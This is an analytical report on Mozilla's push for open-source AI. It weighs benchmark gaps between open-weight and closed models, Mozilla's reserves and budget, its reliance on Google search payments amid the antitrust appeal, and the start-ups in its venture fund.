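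Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed Kimi within two weeks. Fable 5.2's score of 368 doesn't affect the lag in days, which depends only on when a closed model first reached Kimi's level, but the gap in points has widened. In October, Schock's *Aufholjagd* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. By 4 December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

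These scores may not be strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis revises the index. The older Kimi K3 scored 57 in the summer and 44 in October, though the model itself surely did not get worse. Even if a revision explains part of the change, the near-tie that Mozilla reported in September was over by December. It hardly lasted beyond 1 September, the last day in Mozilla's data. By Raschka's count, Fable 5.1 reached the level that day that Kimi would match two months later. As Mozilla had warned, the gap "resets every release cycle".

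The longer trend is more favourable to open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024, they took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, they matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after 6. The analysis concludes that the time halves with each era. Three eras are not many for a trend, though, and by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the closed labs have released better ones.

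The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a score of 171 for the leading closed models and caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

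### Good enough for what?

Mozilla's breakdown shows large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 led a ranking of website code in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote what. It nearly matched OpenAI's Sol on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8, but trailed Fable 5 on real software engineering problems, 81.2 to 86.6. It trailed most clearly in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Not every customer will pay three times as much for that advantage.

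Mozilla notes that most of the scores in this breakdown come from the companies that make the models. A company can choose which test results to publish and how to run the tests. Cloutier and colleagues avoided much of this problem by running most of their tests themselves. Kimi K3 still beat Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they and their colleagues preferred Fable for daily work. One reason they give is the software Anthropic has built around its models. Another is that developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

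Epoch's staff found something similar when they tried to automate their own jobs. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models "struggled even on well-defined tasks". No model was reliably good enough to replace the staff. The test was small and came too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it deserves more weight than its size suggests because no vendor chose the tasks and no lab could have trained for them.

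Krikorian would probably reply that most work is easier than Epoch's. "You do not need to drive a Ferrari to go to the supermarket," he told Artifacts, and he expects open models to cover about 80 percent of uses. He may be right, and the survey partly supports him, since so many developers already have open models in production. But respondents did not have to say what share of their work the models could do.

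Hardware is a more serious obstacle to owning AI. The open models that score close to the leaders are far too large for most companies to run. Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight AI chips each, according to NeuronFeed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion weights for its successor, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. The leaders score about 60 on the Intelligence Index. According to Mozilla, the best open model that runs on a single server is 10 points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single chip is 23 points below.

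A small company therefore has to choose between running a much weaker model itself and renting a nearly leading one from a hosting company. If it rents, it can at least change hosts. The 3-point gap in Mozilla's headline applies only to the rented model.

### OpenRouter's usage figures

Mozilla's evidence on actual use comes mainly from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight. On 3 August, a DeepSeek model took first place by number of requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks.

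Such figures exclude most of the market. OpenRouter's data does not cover conversations in the ChatGPT app or requests that companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's main attraction is that it makes models easy to compare and switch, so its customers are likely to be more sensitive to price than others, which may overstate the share of open models. The data also omits open models that companies run on their own machines, which may understate that share.

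The sample is small, too. The July report used a dataset of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. Cloutier and colleagues write that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. At that rate, Fireworks would process as many tokens as the whole dataset contains in two and a half days. This suggests that open models are heavily used outside OpenRouter, and that OpenRouter's rankings are a poor basis for estimating open models' share of all use.

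Mozilla wrote in July that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and earn only 4 percent of the revenue. If both figures described the same market, closed models would earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. The list prices of the best open and closed models differ by far less than that, so either the figures cover different markets or most of the open traffic goes to very cheap models.

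The money still goes to the closed companies. Cloutier and colleagues put the growth in Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion since May 2025, when it released its coding agent Claude Code to the public. Open models were catching up faster than ever over the same period. Anthropic might have grown even more without them, and investors worry that cheap open models will eventually destroy the leading labs' profits. But so far, customers have still chosen a closed model in large numbers, even with a nearly equal open one available.

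### Dependence on Chinese labs

Seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten for August were Chinese. A timeline in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists four important open-weight releases between January and August 2026, all from Chinese companies: three from Z.ai and one from Moonshot. The most recent American model on the timeline is one OpenAI released in August 2025.

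Krikorian calls this a "concentration risk" and says the same about closed models, nearly all of which come from American companies. Mozilla's strategy paper had already listed an end to open-model releases as a threat. But in his introduction to the September edition, Krikorian wrote that over the summer a major American lab had returned to open weights and Washington had considered a ban but decided against it.

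Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how far open models would lag without the Chinese ones. On 3 December the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. It was 177 days behind the closed leaders, so without Chinese models the lag would have been about six months instead of three. That would set open AI back but hardly end it. If the length of the tasks closed models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks a little less than half as long as the leaders can. This estimate assumes that Amazon keeps releasing open models, and the lag without Chinese models would have been longer before Ergo came out in December.

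Open-weight releases could also end for lack of money. Training a leading model is expensive, and a lab that gives away the weights has to compete with every company that hosts the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, and DeepSeek has raised its prices. Artifacts asked Krikorian who would build future open models, and suggested governments, the leading labs and "companies like Mozilla". He did not propose that Mozilla train one. He thought governments could pay but are slow. Companies that sell computing infrastructure might give models away to attract customers, and a hardware maker such as Samsung might do so to support its devices. He also imagined a leading lab releasing an open model for everyday work and charging for a stronger one, which would leave customers dependent on the leading labs for anything difficult.

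## The $1.4 billion in reserves and what Mozilla spends

Given Mozilla's finances, it is understandable that Krikorian did not propose that it train a leading open model. Mozilla has far less money for AI than some headlines suggested in January 2026. Jungco cited the full $1.4 billion in the headline and wrote that Mozilla planned to use its reserves to support AI projects.

Mozilla encouraged this reading by pledging its reserves to the alliance's cause, but the chapter containing that pledge also includes a budget. Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026, roughly 80 percent of it on core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird and 20 percent on "trustworthy, open source AI". Jungco also reported these numbers, further down the article.

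### The 2026 budget

The AI share comes to

0.20 × $650 million = $130 million

which leaves $520 million for core products. Since 130 / 1,400 ≈ 0.093, the AI share equals about 9 percent of the reserves. That is only a comparison of size, though, since Mozilla can pay for some or all of the budget from that year's income.

The $130 million has to cover AI features in Mozilla's own products, investments in start-ups and developer tools, grants, fellowships and community programmes. A new AI feature in Firefox therefore seems to count towards the 20 percent, even though Firefox is a core product. Mozilla's chapter doesn't break the total down by purpose, but older figures allow a rough guess. Mozilla says it has put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020, or around $25 million a year, and not all of that went to AI. Its $35 million venture fund had invested $12.7 million after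 about two years, according to *Financing an Open Internet*, an account of the group's money by its finance and operations chiefs, Muhlheim and Plohman. If both continued at the same pace in 2026, they would use about $30 million. That would leave around $100 million for Mozilla's own tools and products, so most of the money for the "rebel alliance" probably stays inside Mozilla.

Mozilla lists investments in start-ups under the 20 percent, so the $650 million apparently includes its venture stakes. Accountants wouldn't normally treat these as an expense, because buying shares swaps one asset for another and leads to a recorded loss only if the shares fall in value. The $650 million may therefore be more than the expenses in the audited accounts for 2026, but the difference of about $6 million a year hardly matters.

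### Where the reserves came from

The closest measure of "reserves" in the Mozilla Foundation's audited accounts, which include its companies, is net assets, meaning everything the group owns minus everything it owes. Net assets were $843.0 million at the end of 2020 and grew by 58 percent over the next three years. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net assets at the end of the year | Increase | Royalties, mostly from search | Subscriptions and advertising |
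|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,054.2 | 211.2 | 527.6 | 56.6 |
| 2022 | 1,197.8 | 143.6 | 510.4 | 75.7 |
| 2023 | 1,336.0 | 138.1 | 494.9 | 64.8 |

Mozilla built up its reserves mostly by earning more from Firefox than it spent. According to the Mozilla Foundation, its investments lost more value in 2022 than they paid in interest and dividends, so all of that year's increase in reserves came from other sources. In 2023, the investments brought in $71.4 million, about half of that year's increase.

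One reason for the change is that Mozilla began to invest differently. Until the end of 2022, Muhlheim and Plohman write, it held its reserves only in bonds and similar fixed-income securities that it could sell quickly. Since then it has aimed for a return above inflation while keeping enough money readily available for emergencies and opportunities. They do not give the new mix of investments, but seeking a higher return usually means taking more risk. If the reserves lost a tenth of their value in a bad year for markets, Mozilla would lose $140 million, more than its AI budget for 2026.

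Donors have almost no say in how Mozilla uses the money. At the end of 2023, the Mozilla Foundation reported $4.9 million in net assets with donor restrictions, less than half a percent of the total. Its tax-exempt status is a looser constraint. Mozilla wrote in its strategy paper that its charitable programmes are central to that status and must keep pace with its growing investment returns, so it has to spend more on work that isn't meant to make money as those returns rise.

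Most of the $1.4 billion must be in the Mozilla Foundation's companies, because the charity itself had net assets of only $117.5 million in 2024. Its revenue that year was $37.2 million and its expenses were $41.2 million. These figures exclude the companies. They come from the Foundation's Form 990, the annual return that US charities file with the tax authority, as listed in Nonprofit Explorer, ProPublica's database of American non-profits.

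Mozilla was probably still saving in 2024. Its January report mentions $620 million in "asset growth since 2020". If that covers the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, adding it to total assets at the end of 2020 gives $1,586 million, which is $110 million more than at the end of 2023. If Mozilla meant net assets over the same period, the gain in 2024 was $127 million.

Mozilla's income could well cover its 2026 budget too. It reported $658.5 million in "Firefox related income" for 2024, slightly more than the $650 million it planned to spend in 2026, and it also has donations and investment returns. So Mozilla may be able to pay for all its AI work without using its reserves. But the accounts it published with the January report stop at 2024, so they don't show whether income held up in 2025 and 2026.

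Royalties fell in both 2022 and 2023 while costs rose. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) puts total expenses for 2023 at $496 million, up $71 million from 2022, with software development accounting for $40 million of the rise. Mozilla plans to spend about 31 percent more than that in 2026. Royalties, subscriptions and advertising together brought in $559.7 million in 2023. If "Firefox related income" covers the same sources, it rose by 18 percent in 2024, which would be a remarkable recovery after two years of falling royalties. Mozilla doesn't define the phrase in its report, so it may cover more.

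### Search income and the Google case

Nearly all this income depends on deals in which search companies pay Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox. Google is the default in most of the world and by far the most important payer.

Mozilla's strategy paper puts search at about 85 percent of revenue in one place and 80 percent in another. The difference may come from whether investment returns are counted. In 2023, royalties made up about 86 percent of the group's income excluding those returns and 77 percent including them. Mozilla does not publish Google's share separately, but its list of targets includes "non-search / non-google revenue", as if the two were practically the same.

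This makes Mozilla vulnerable to a court case to which it is not a party. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over the deals that made it the default search engine in Firefox, in Apple's Safari and on Android phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reports that the September 2025 remedy bars Google for six years from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, Chrome or its AI assistant Gemini. Google may still pay companies such as Apple and Mozilla to distribute its search engine.

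Mehta allowed the payments because a ban might harm the companies that receive them. Those companies might keep Google as the default without being paid, because their users want it, or take money from a search engine that Mehta considers worse.

This was close to the best possible result for Mozilla, which can keep Google's money and also make room for Google's competitors. *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Firefox added Startpage, a search engine that advertises its privacy, as a built-in option in five European countries, and began to use the search company Exa for AI answers. Firefox users were already making over a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons. More partners would reduce Mozilla's dependence on Google but not on search.

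Still, Mehta allowed the payments without requiring Google to offer Mozilla a new deal on the same terms. Google has less reason to do so than it did ten years ago because Firefox now has a small share of the browser market.

The remedy may not last, either. Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. Mulholland (2026) argued for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to, and cited testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they chose Google for its quality. The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In July, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), they asked the appeals court to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google share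 its advertising revenue with distributors.

The argument for a ban is that if Google became a monopolist by paying for defaults, letting it keep paying leaves the cause in place. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, pointed out in *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) that Mehta condemned the payments in one ruling but did not ban them in the next. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

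Mozilla responded with its own brief in August. It said that Mehta's remedy gave competitors a fair chance against Google without eliminating several distributors of search, according to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). Mozilla warned that a ban could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", as quoted in MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). It had used the same words in an earlier brief to Mehta's court. A browser engine is the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on screen. Chrome and Edge share Google's engine and Safari uses Apple's, so the loss of Firefox's engine would give large companies even more control over the web.

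Mozilla's claim that no other search engine could replace Google's money has some support, though Mozilla has an obvious interest in describing the consequences as severe. Its own research suggests that revenue would fall sharply if Microsoft's Bing became the default. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in 2014 and later went back to Google because users preferred it, as Google noted in the appeals court brief described in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Microsoft also has no reason to offer much if Google can't bid at all.

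Mozilla formally supports neither side in the case, but on payments it wants the same result as Google, the monopolist that makes Chrome. Mozilla's opposition to concentrated power in AI relies on income that US antitrust enforcers consider part of the problem in search.

The appeals court was unlikely to decide before 2027. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not yet scheduled one when the government filed its final brief on 21 October. If the judges uphold the remedy, Google can keep paying Mozilla. If they side with the enforcers, they could ban the payments or send the case back to Mehta, which would take more time. If Google wins outright, it would be free to insist on exclusive deals again, and Mozilla could lose some of its freedom to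 work with competitors such as Startpage.

### How long the reserves would last

If Google's payments did stop, Mozilla would have to live on its savings and its smaller sources of income. The number of years it could do so is

reserves / (yearly spending − yearly income)

The table applies this to three cases, using the strategy paper's estimate of $90 million a year in non-search revenue. The last column assumes that the remaining money earns 4 percent a year after inflation and that Mozilla withdraws what it needs at the end of each year.

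| Case | Yearly withdrawal | Years with no return | Years with a 4% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings pay for the AI budget, and income covers everything else | $130 million | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| Search income stops and spending stays at $650 million | $560 million | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Search income stops and Mozilla halves its spending | $235 million | 6.0 | 6.9 |

These are simplifications. If Mozilla halved its spending, it would probably also lose some of the $90 million, because part of that comes from advertising in Firefox. It would have to make redundancy payments, but it would no doubt find another search partner, even if a poor one.

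In the first case, Mozilla can afford its AI plans for a long time, as long as Google keeps paying. In the second, it has two and a half years, which is enough time to reorganise but not to build a new business of the same size. Mozilla therefore can't treat the reserves as a fund for AI, because it can't count on money it has put into start-ups or new AI products if the appeals court bans the payments. Mozilla calls itself independent and says it can make long-term bets. With $1.4 billion and no debt, this is true for a while, but it would have much more freedom with a second large source of income.

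### The financial targets to 2028

The group's targets for 2028 are supposed to produce one. Starting from about $90 million in 2025, non-search revenue should grow by 20 percent a year:

$90 million × 1.2³ ≈ $156 million in 2028

That would be real progress, but it is still less than a quarter of what Mozilla planned to spend in 2026. If search income then stopped and spending stayed the same, the reserves would last 2.8 years instead of 2.5. Non-search revenue would have to grow 20 percent a year for almost eleven years, until about 2036, to cover a $650 million budget.

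Past growth has been slower. Income from subscriptions and advertising rose by a third in 2022 and fell by 14 percent in 2023. Muhlheim and Plohman blamed the fall on weak advertising in a few industries that Mozilla relied on too much. With contributions and other small items included, the 2023 total was about $78 million. If Mozilla counts the same items as non-search revenue, that revenue grew only about 7 percent a year to reach $90 million in 2025.

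Only one of Mozilla's organisations, presumably Mozilla Corporation, earned more than $25 million from outside sources in 2025, and the target is three. The maker of Thunderbird is a plausible second. Its users gave it $8.6 million in 2023, so its income would have to roughly triple in five years. The paid email service that Mozilla promised for 2026 might help. The Foundation, which received $6.5 million in contributions in 2024, is further from the $25 million mark.

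Mozilla also has a less prominent target for the money its companies send to Mozilla.org. The companies pay to use brands such as Firefox, and Mozilla calls these payments royalties, as it does the separate payments from search partners. Together with dividends, the brand payments came to $24 million in 2025, and the target is for the total to grow by 10 percent a year, to about $32 million in 2028. Mozilla.org can pass this money on to charitable programmes, but most of it presumably comes from Mozilla Corporation's search income, so it doesn't make the group less dependent on Google.

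By December 2026 Mozilla had made some progress, mostly by launching new products. In September the Mozilla Data Collective (2026) said that it had raised $5 million in funding and separately passed its milestone for annualised revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. In October Mozilla introduced a browser for organisations. *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* presents it as an independent choice for institutions that are reconsidering who controls their technology. Selling to businesses is one of the few proven ways to earn money from open source software, and it doesn't depend on advertising. It is too early to know how many organisations will pay for the browser.

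Another attempt failed in the autumn, when Mozilla decided to shut down Solo on 30 November. The service, which helped people build and host websites with AI, had opened in 2024 and had about 54,000 users, according to OpenNET's *Mozilla сворачивает проект Solo* (2026).

### Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading AI companies have raised what Jungco calls "tens of billions" of dollars. That means at least $20 billion, which is 14 times Mozilla's reserves and about 150 times its AI budget for 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mozilla, because the companies have already spent part of what they raised, while Mozilla still has its savings.

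Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, by the SemiAnalysis estimate. That added revenue alone comes to about $178 million a day, which is more than Mozilla planned to spend on AI in all of 2026. In about eight days, it adds up to as much as Mozilla has saved since 1998. Revenue isn't profit, though, and Anthropic has enormous bills for computing power.

With so much less money than its rivals, Mozilla can't compete in training leading models or give millions of people free access to an expensive chatbot in the hope of earning money from them later. But $130 million could still matter, because software that makes models easy to replace costs far less to write than a leading model costs to train. Mozilla also has no shareholders waiting for a return, so it can support a useful tool for years before the tool makes money. This only helps if Mozilla chooses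 its projects well and sticks with them.

### Should the money go to Firefox instead?

Many of Mozilla's critics think it should spend its money on Firefox and will lose whatever it puts into AI. BohwaZ, who writes on the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, read the Foundation's Form 990 for 2024 and objected that the Foundation had lost $4 million, spent almost $11 million on advocacy for "trustworthy AI", and laid off staff despite having $117 million in assets. The Foundation cut 30 percent of its staff in 2024 and dropped its advocacy division. BohwaZ also questioned a $6.2 million payment to Mitchell Baker, who had stepped down as head of Mozilla Corporation in February 2024, but acknowledged that the figure might be a mistake.

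The loss itself isn't alarming, since at $4 million a year the Foundation would take almost three decades to use up its net assets. And $11 million wouldn't have changed much for Firefox, since it equals about 2 percent of what the whole group spent in 2023. The complaint about layoffs is harder to dismiss, because the Foundation could clearly have afforded to keep more people. It had evidently decided to do other work. BohwaZ thought Mozilla Corporation had probably done much better than the Foundation that year, which fits the $658.5 million in Firefox-related income that Mozilla later reported.

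Mozilla answers such critics first by pointing to its budget, which gives core products four times as much as AI. It also wrote in its January report that improving Firefox and Thunderbird remained a primary focus, and that both were a starting point for its AI work. Its second answer is that it needs new products to survive. Muhlheim and Plohman argue that Mozilla has to make "big bets" on them because the browser market is under pressure and Firefox may lose revenue. On this view, AI spending protects Firefox, which is at risk as long as it has only one large customer.

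If Mozilla took the critics' advice and moved the entire $130 million to its core products, their budget would rise by less than a quarter, because some of the money already pays for AI features in Firefox. The increase could pay for a lot of engineering, but it probably wouldn't win back many users, because a better Firefox would still have to compete with Google's search page and Android phones. If it did win them back, Mozilla would earn more from search but depend on Google as much as before.

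The critics have a stronger case when they say that Mozilla will lose the money. Mozilla had other failures before Solo. In early 2024 Mozilla Corporation gave up Mozilla Social, a social network, and Hubs, a virtual reality service, after both had added to its rising costs in 2023. Closing weak products quickly is sensible. Investors in new technology expect most attempts to fail, but they need an occasional large success to pay for the failures, and no Mozilla product since Firefox has earned nearly as much revenue.

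Mozilla has good reason to seek income outside search, but less reason to expect it from AI. Chatbots and agents are expensive to run, as Mozilla's own strategy paper warns, and its competitors can afford to sell them below cost. Some of the work, such as grants, isn't meant to earn money and deserves a different standard. For the rest, Mozilla could best answer its critics by publishing what each AI project costs and earns, since the January report gives only the 20 percent figure.

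## Venture stakes and grants to outside groups

Some of Mozilla's AI money goes to organisations it does not control. Its investment fund, Mozilla Ventures, buys small stakes in start-ups, and the Mozilla Foundation gives grants and fellowships. Mozilla hopes that mission-driven companies and non-profits can together become "a counterforce to the big players", although none could alone.

Mozilla (2022) announced the fund on 2 November 2022 with an initial $35 million, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first three investments had little to do with companies like OpenAI. Secure AI Labs gives medical researchers secure access to patient data, Block Party helps people harassed on social media filter what reaches them, and heylogin manages passwords for businesses. About two years later Nanabhay, in *Backing bold ideas*, counted more than 45 start-ups, and Mozilla added ten in 2025.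 Those counts are consistent with the figure of about 55 in Mozilla Ventures' *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’*, an account of a discussion among investors and charitable funders in February 2026.

### One fund, with only Mozilla's money

When Mozilla introduced the fund, it expected it to "grow through partnerships with other investors". The fund was still $35 million in February 2026, and there is no sign that Mozilla has since raised a second one or brought outside investors into the first. Mozilla's strategy paper calls it "Fund I", so Mozilla evidently has a successor in mind. Mozilla lists three directors for Mozilla Ventures: Surman, Mozilla's chief operating officer Amy Keating, and Bob Lisbonne, who ran Netscape's browser division when the Mozilla project began there. All three are insiders, which is consistent with a fund that invests only Mozilla's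 money, but outside investors in a venture fund don't usually get such seats.

Having no outside investors limits what the fund can buy but gives Mozilla more freedom. One participant in the February discussion complained that investors who want their money back in five to seven years are too impatient for safe, auditable AI, and asked for "longer money". Mozilla allows 10 to 12 years per fund, which is roughly normal for venture capital, but it can wait longer because no outside investor can press it to sell.

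Mozilla promised in January to expand its venture investments in 2026. The fund introduced at least three new companies on its blog between February and April: Adaption, Galtea and Era. Its posts from May to August are about companies already in the portfolio. Unless it made many unpublicised investments, the fund was not investing noticeably faster than in 2025.

### How Mozilla chooses a company

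Surman told TIME in October 2022 how Mozilla chooses its investments. Mozilla first checks that a company's vision and product advance at least one principle of the Mozilla Manifesto, such as privacy, human dignity or transparency, and harm none. It then looks at the founder, the team and the market, as any investor would. Surman said that applying Mozilla's values was "really the only thing that's different". He wanted good returns but not the "huge crypto multiples" that other funds were chasing.

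Mozilla Ventures says it typically invests at the pre-seed and seed stages, when a start-up first sells shares to professional investors and may have little more than a team and an early product. The fund can invest anywhere in the world and occasionally joins a later round if a company fits the mission especially well.

Founders may also sign one of Mozilla's side letters. Mozilla's *Summary Portfolio Strategy* (June 2025) describes these only as "a lightweight tool for aligning with founders". Mozilla's stated goals for the fund in that paper, which do not include weakening OpenAI or Anthropic, are to build Mozilla's credibility as an investor, act as a "radar" for trends, talent and partners, connect Mozilla to founders who share its values, and over time replenish the reserves and ideally enlarge them.

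A start-up that makes Claude safer for a bank to use can pass the Manifesto check as easily as one that helps the bank replace Claude, since both can claim to advance security or transparency. The check also works best before Mozilla has paid. If a company later changes course, Mozilla can refuse to invest again, but it can't recover the money it has already invested.

### What an average stake buys

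Mozilla doesn't publish its stake in each company, but its totals allow a rough estimate. The fund had invested $12.7 million at about the time that Nanabhay counted 45 companies:

$12.7 million / 45 ≈ $282,000 per company

If it had spent its entire $35 million on the 55 companies of early 2026, the average would be

$35 million / 55 ≈ $636,000 per company

The true average is probably closer to the first figure, because venture funds have running costs and usually keep some money to invest further in the companies that do well. At $282,000 each, 55 companies would have cost $15.5 million, leaving more than half of the fund unspent.

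An investor's share of a start-up is the amount it pays divided by the company's value after the funding round. If new investors get a fifth of the company in each of three later rounds and Mozilla doesn't take part, Mozilla keeps 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of its original share.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's investment | $282,000 | $636,000 |
| Share at the start | 2.8% | 6.4% |
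| Share after three more rounds | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Mozilla's part of a $500 million sale | $7 million | $16 million |
| Sale price at which this one stake would repay the whole $35 million | $2.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

A shareholder with a few percent of a company can vote and ask questions, and founders may well listen to one they like. But a shareholder that small normally has no board seat and cannot decide whom the company sells to, which models it uses or whether its code stays open.

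The last row also shows how large a success the fund needs to make up for its failures. If Mozilla had left the $35 million in investments earning 4 percent a year after inflation, it would have about $54 million after 11 years. The fund has to return more than that to add more to the reserves than ordinary investing would, though Mozilla may reasonably accept less in exchange for contacts and knowledge.

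### What the companies do

Fiddler sells software that companies use to monitor their AI models and agents. It raised $30 million from eleven investors in January, according to Associated Press' *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane* (2026). RPS Ventures led the round, and Mozilla was one of seven existing shareholders that joined, alongside much larger firms such as Lightspeed and Insight Partners. The round was nearly as large as Mozilla's whole fund, and an average Mozilla investment would have made up between 1 and 2 percent of the money raised.

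Fiddler can sell more as companies use more agents, whoever supplies the models, so it benefits from the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fiddler could still slightly reduce its customers' dependence on them, because a company that measures its agents with independent software can test a replacement model by the same standards before switching.

Trail, a Munich company, is at the small end of the scale. The news site EU-Startups reported in 2024 that it had raised €1.45 million in a pre-seed round. Its product helps with AI governance, which means keeping track of which AI systems a company uses, what risks they carry and whether they comply with the law. If Mozilla joined that round with an average cheque, it supplied between a fifth and two fifths of the money, so its support can matter a good deal to a company of this size.

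Like Fiddler, Trail can serve customers of closed models. But it may be more useful to those who choose open ones, because they have to produce much of the compliance paperwork that suppliers of closed models provide.

Union.ai, which Mozilla backed in 2025, helps companies turn AI demonstrations into live services. Its engineers created Flyte, an open source program that runs the steps of an AI project in the right order across many machines and restarts any steps that fail. Mozilla Ventures describes the typical problem as a workflow that seems stable in testing but slows down under real traffic. This resembles the production gap that Mozilla found between open and closed models. The software makes it more practical for a company to run its own model, though Union.ai doesn't compete with the makers of closed models, and customers can also build workflows around Claude.

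Oumi comes closer to offering a substitute. Developers use its open source platform to prepare data, train or adapt a model, and test the result. A company that would otherwise send every request to OpenAI can build a small model for one task and keep the weights. It usually starts from someone else's open-weight model, though, because training a good one from scratch is too expensive. Oumi's users therefore rely less on OpenAI, but they still need Moonshot, Amazon or another developer to publish good models.

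Flower makes open source software for federated training. In the simplest version, a central server sends the same model to every participant. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and returns the changed weights. The server averages them, giving more influence to those with more data, and sends out the new model for another round. If one hospital has 3,000 records and another has 1,000, the calculation for each weight is

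new weight = (3,000 / 4,000) × first hospital's weight + (1,000 / 4,000) × second hospital's weight

Neither hospital has to show its records to the other, so organisations can train a model on data that none of them could lawfully or sensibly share. That could offset part of the large AI companies' data advantage. Mozilla wanted more than a financial return from Flower, and in its strategy paper it planned experiments with the company in 2025 to give independent developers access, with users' consent, to data from several applications. Only large integrated companies have that kind of access at present.

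The method is harder to use for very large models. In its basic form, every participant sends back all the weights in every round. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is 2,000 gigabytes. Engineers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, but this usually reduces quality or speed. Flower is therefore more likely to help institutions train specialised models than to help volunteers match GPT-6.2 Astra.

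Adaption challenges the leading companies' approach more directly. In February 2026, Mozilla Ventures explained why it had backed the company's "bet against brute-force AI", the practice of improving models mainly by making them larger and spending more on computing. In May, Adaption introduced AutoScientist, which automates fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a particular skill. If small amounts of well-chosen training can replace a great deal of computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic's capital gives them less of an advantage. But they can use efficient methods too, and if training becomes five times cheaper for everyone, the richest company keeps the same lead in what it can afford.

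Several other companies in the portfolio do make models. Nanabhay names Nous Research, which works on open source AI, and Lelapa AI, which builds language models for Africa that need few resources. Neither tries to match the leading models in every area. Lelapa and Pindo, a company for East African communications, can succeed with languages that large companies serve poorly. According to Mozilla Ventures, I&M Bank Rwanda used Pindo's technology in August 2026 to launch the country's first banking voice agent in Kinyarwanda.

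Most of the portfolio has no such role in open source AI. In June 2025, Mozilla counted "10+" open source AI companies among the fund's roughly 50 holdings. One of them is Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which was already well established when Mozilla invested and had little need for its money.

### What founders reported in Barcelona

From 7 to 9 November 2025, Mozilla brought together 50 founders from 30 of these companies at MozFest in Barcelona to discuss what it takes to sell responsible technology. The resulting report contains 16 essays. *How founders are meeting the moment*, Mozilla's summary of the report, identifies fear as the biggest barrier to adoption. Large companies buy from the largest cloud suppliers because no employee gets fired for choosing them.

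Values did not overcome this fear. Founders reported that buyers wanted reliability and some routine features: a single login for all company software, rules about what each employee may do, and a record of who did what. This supports the view that part of the production gap in large companies comes from how they buy software, and that a better open model would not close that part. The founders had taken money from Mozilla and were speaking at its festival, but they had little reason to invent this complaint.

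The founders were more optimistic about openness as a business advantage. Mozilla cites Union.ai, Oumi and Jozu, which promotes an open standard for packaging AI models, as evidence that openness can be a "moat", investors' term for protection from competitors. The argument is that competitors can copy the code but not the community around it, whose members find faults, write extensions and keep using the software out of habit. One founder added that such a community takes years to nurture.

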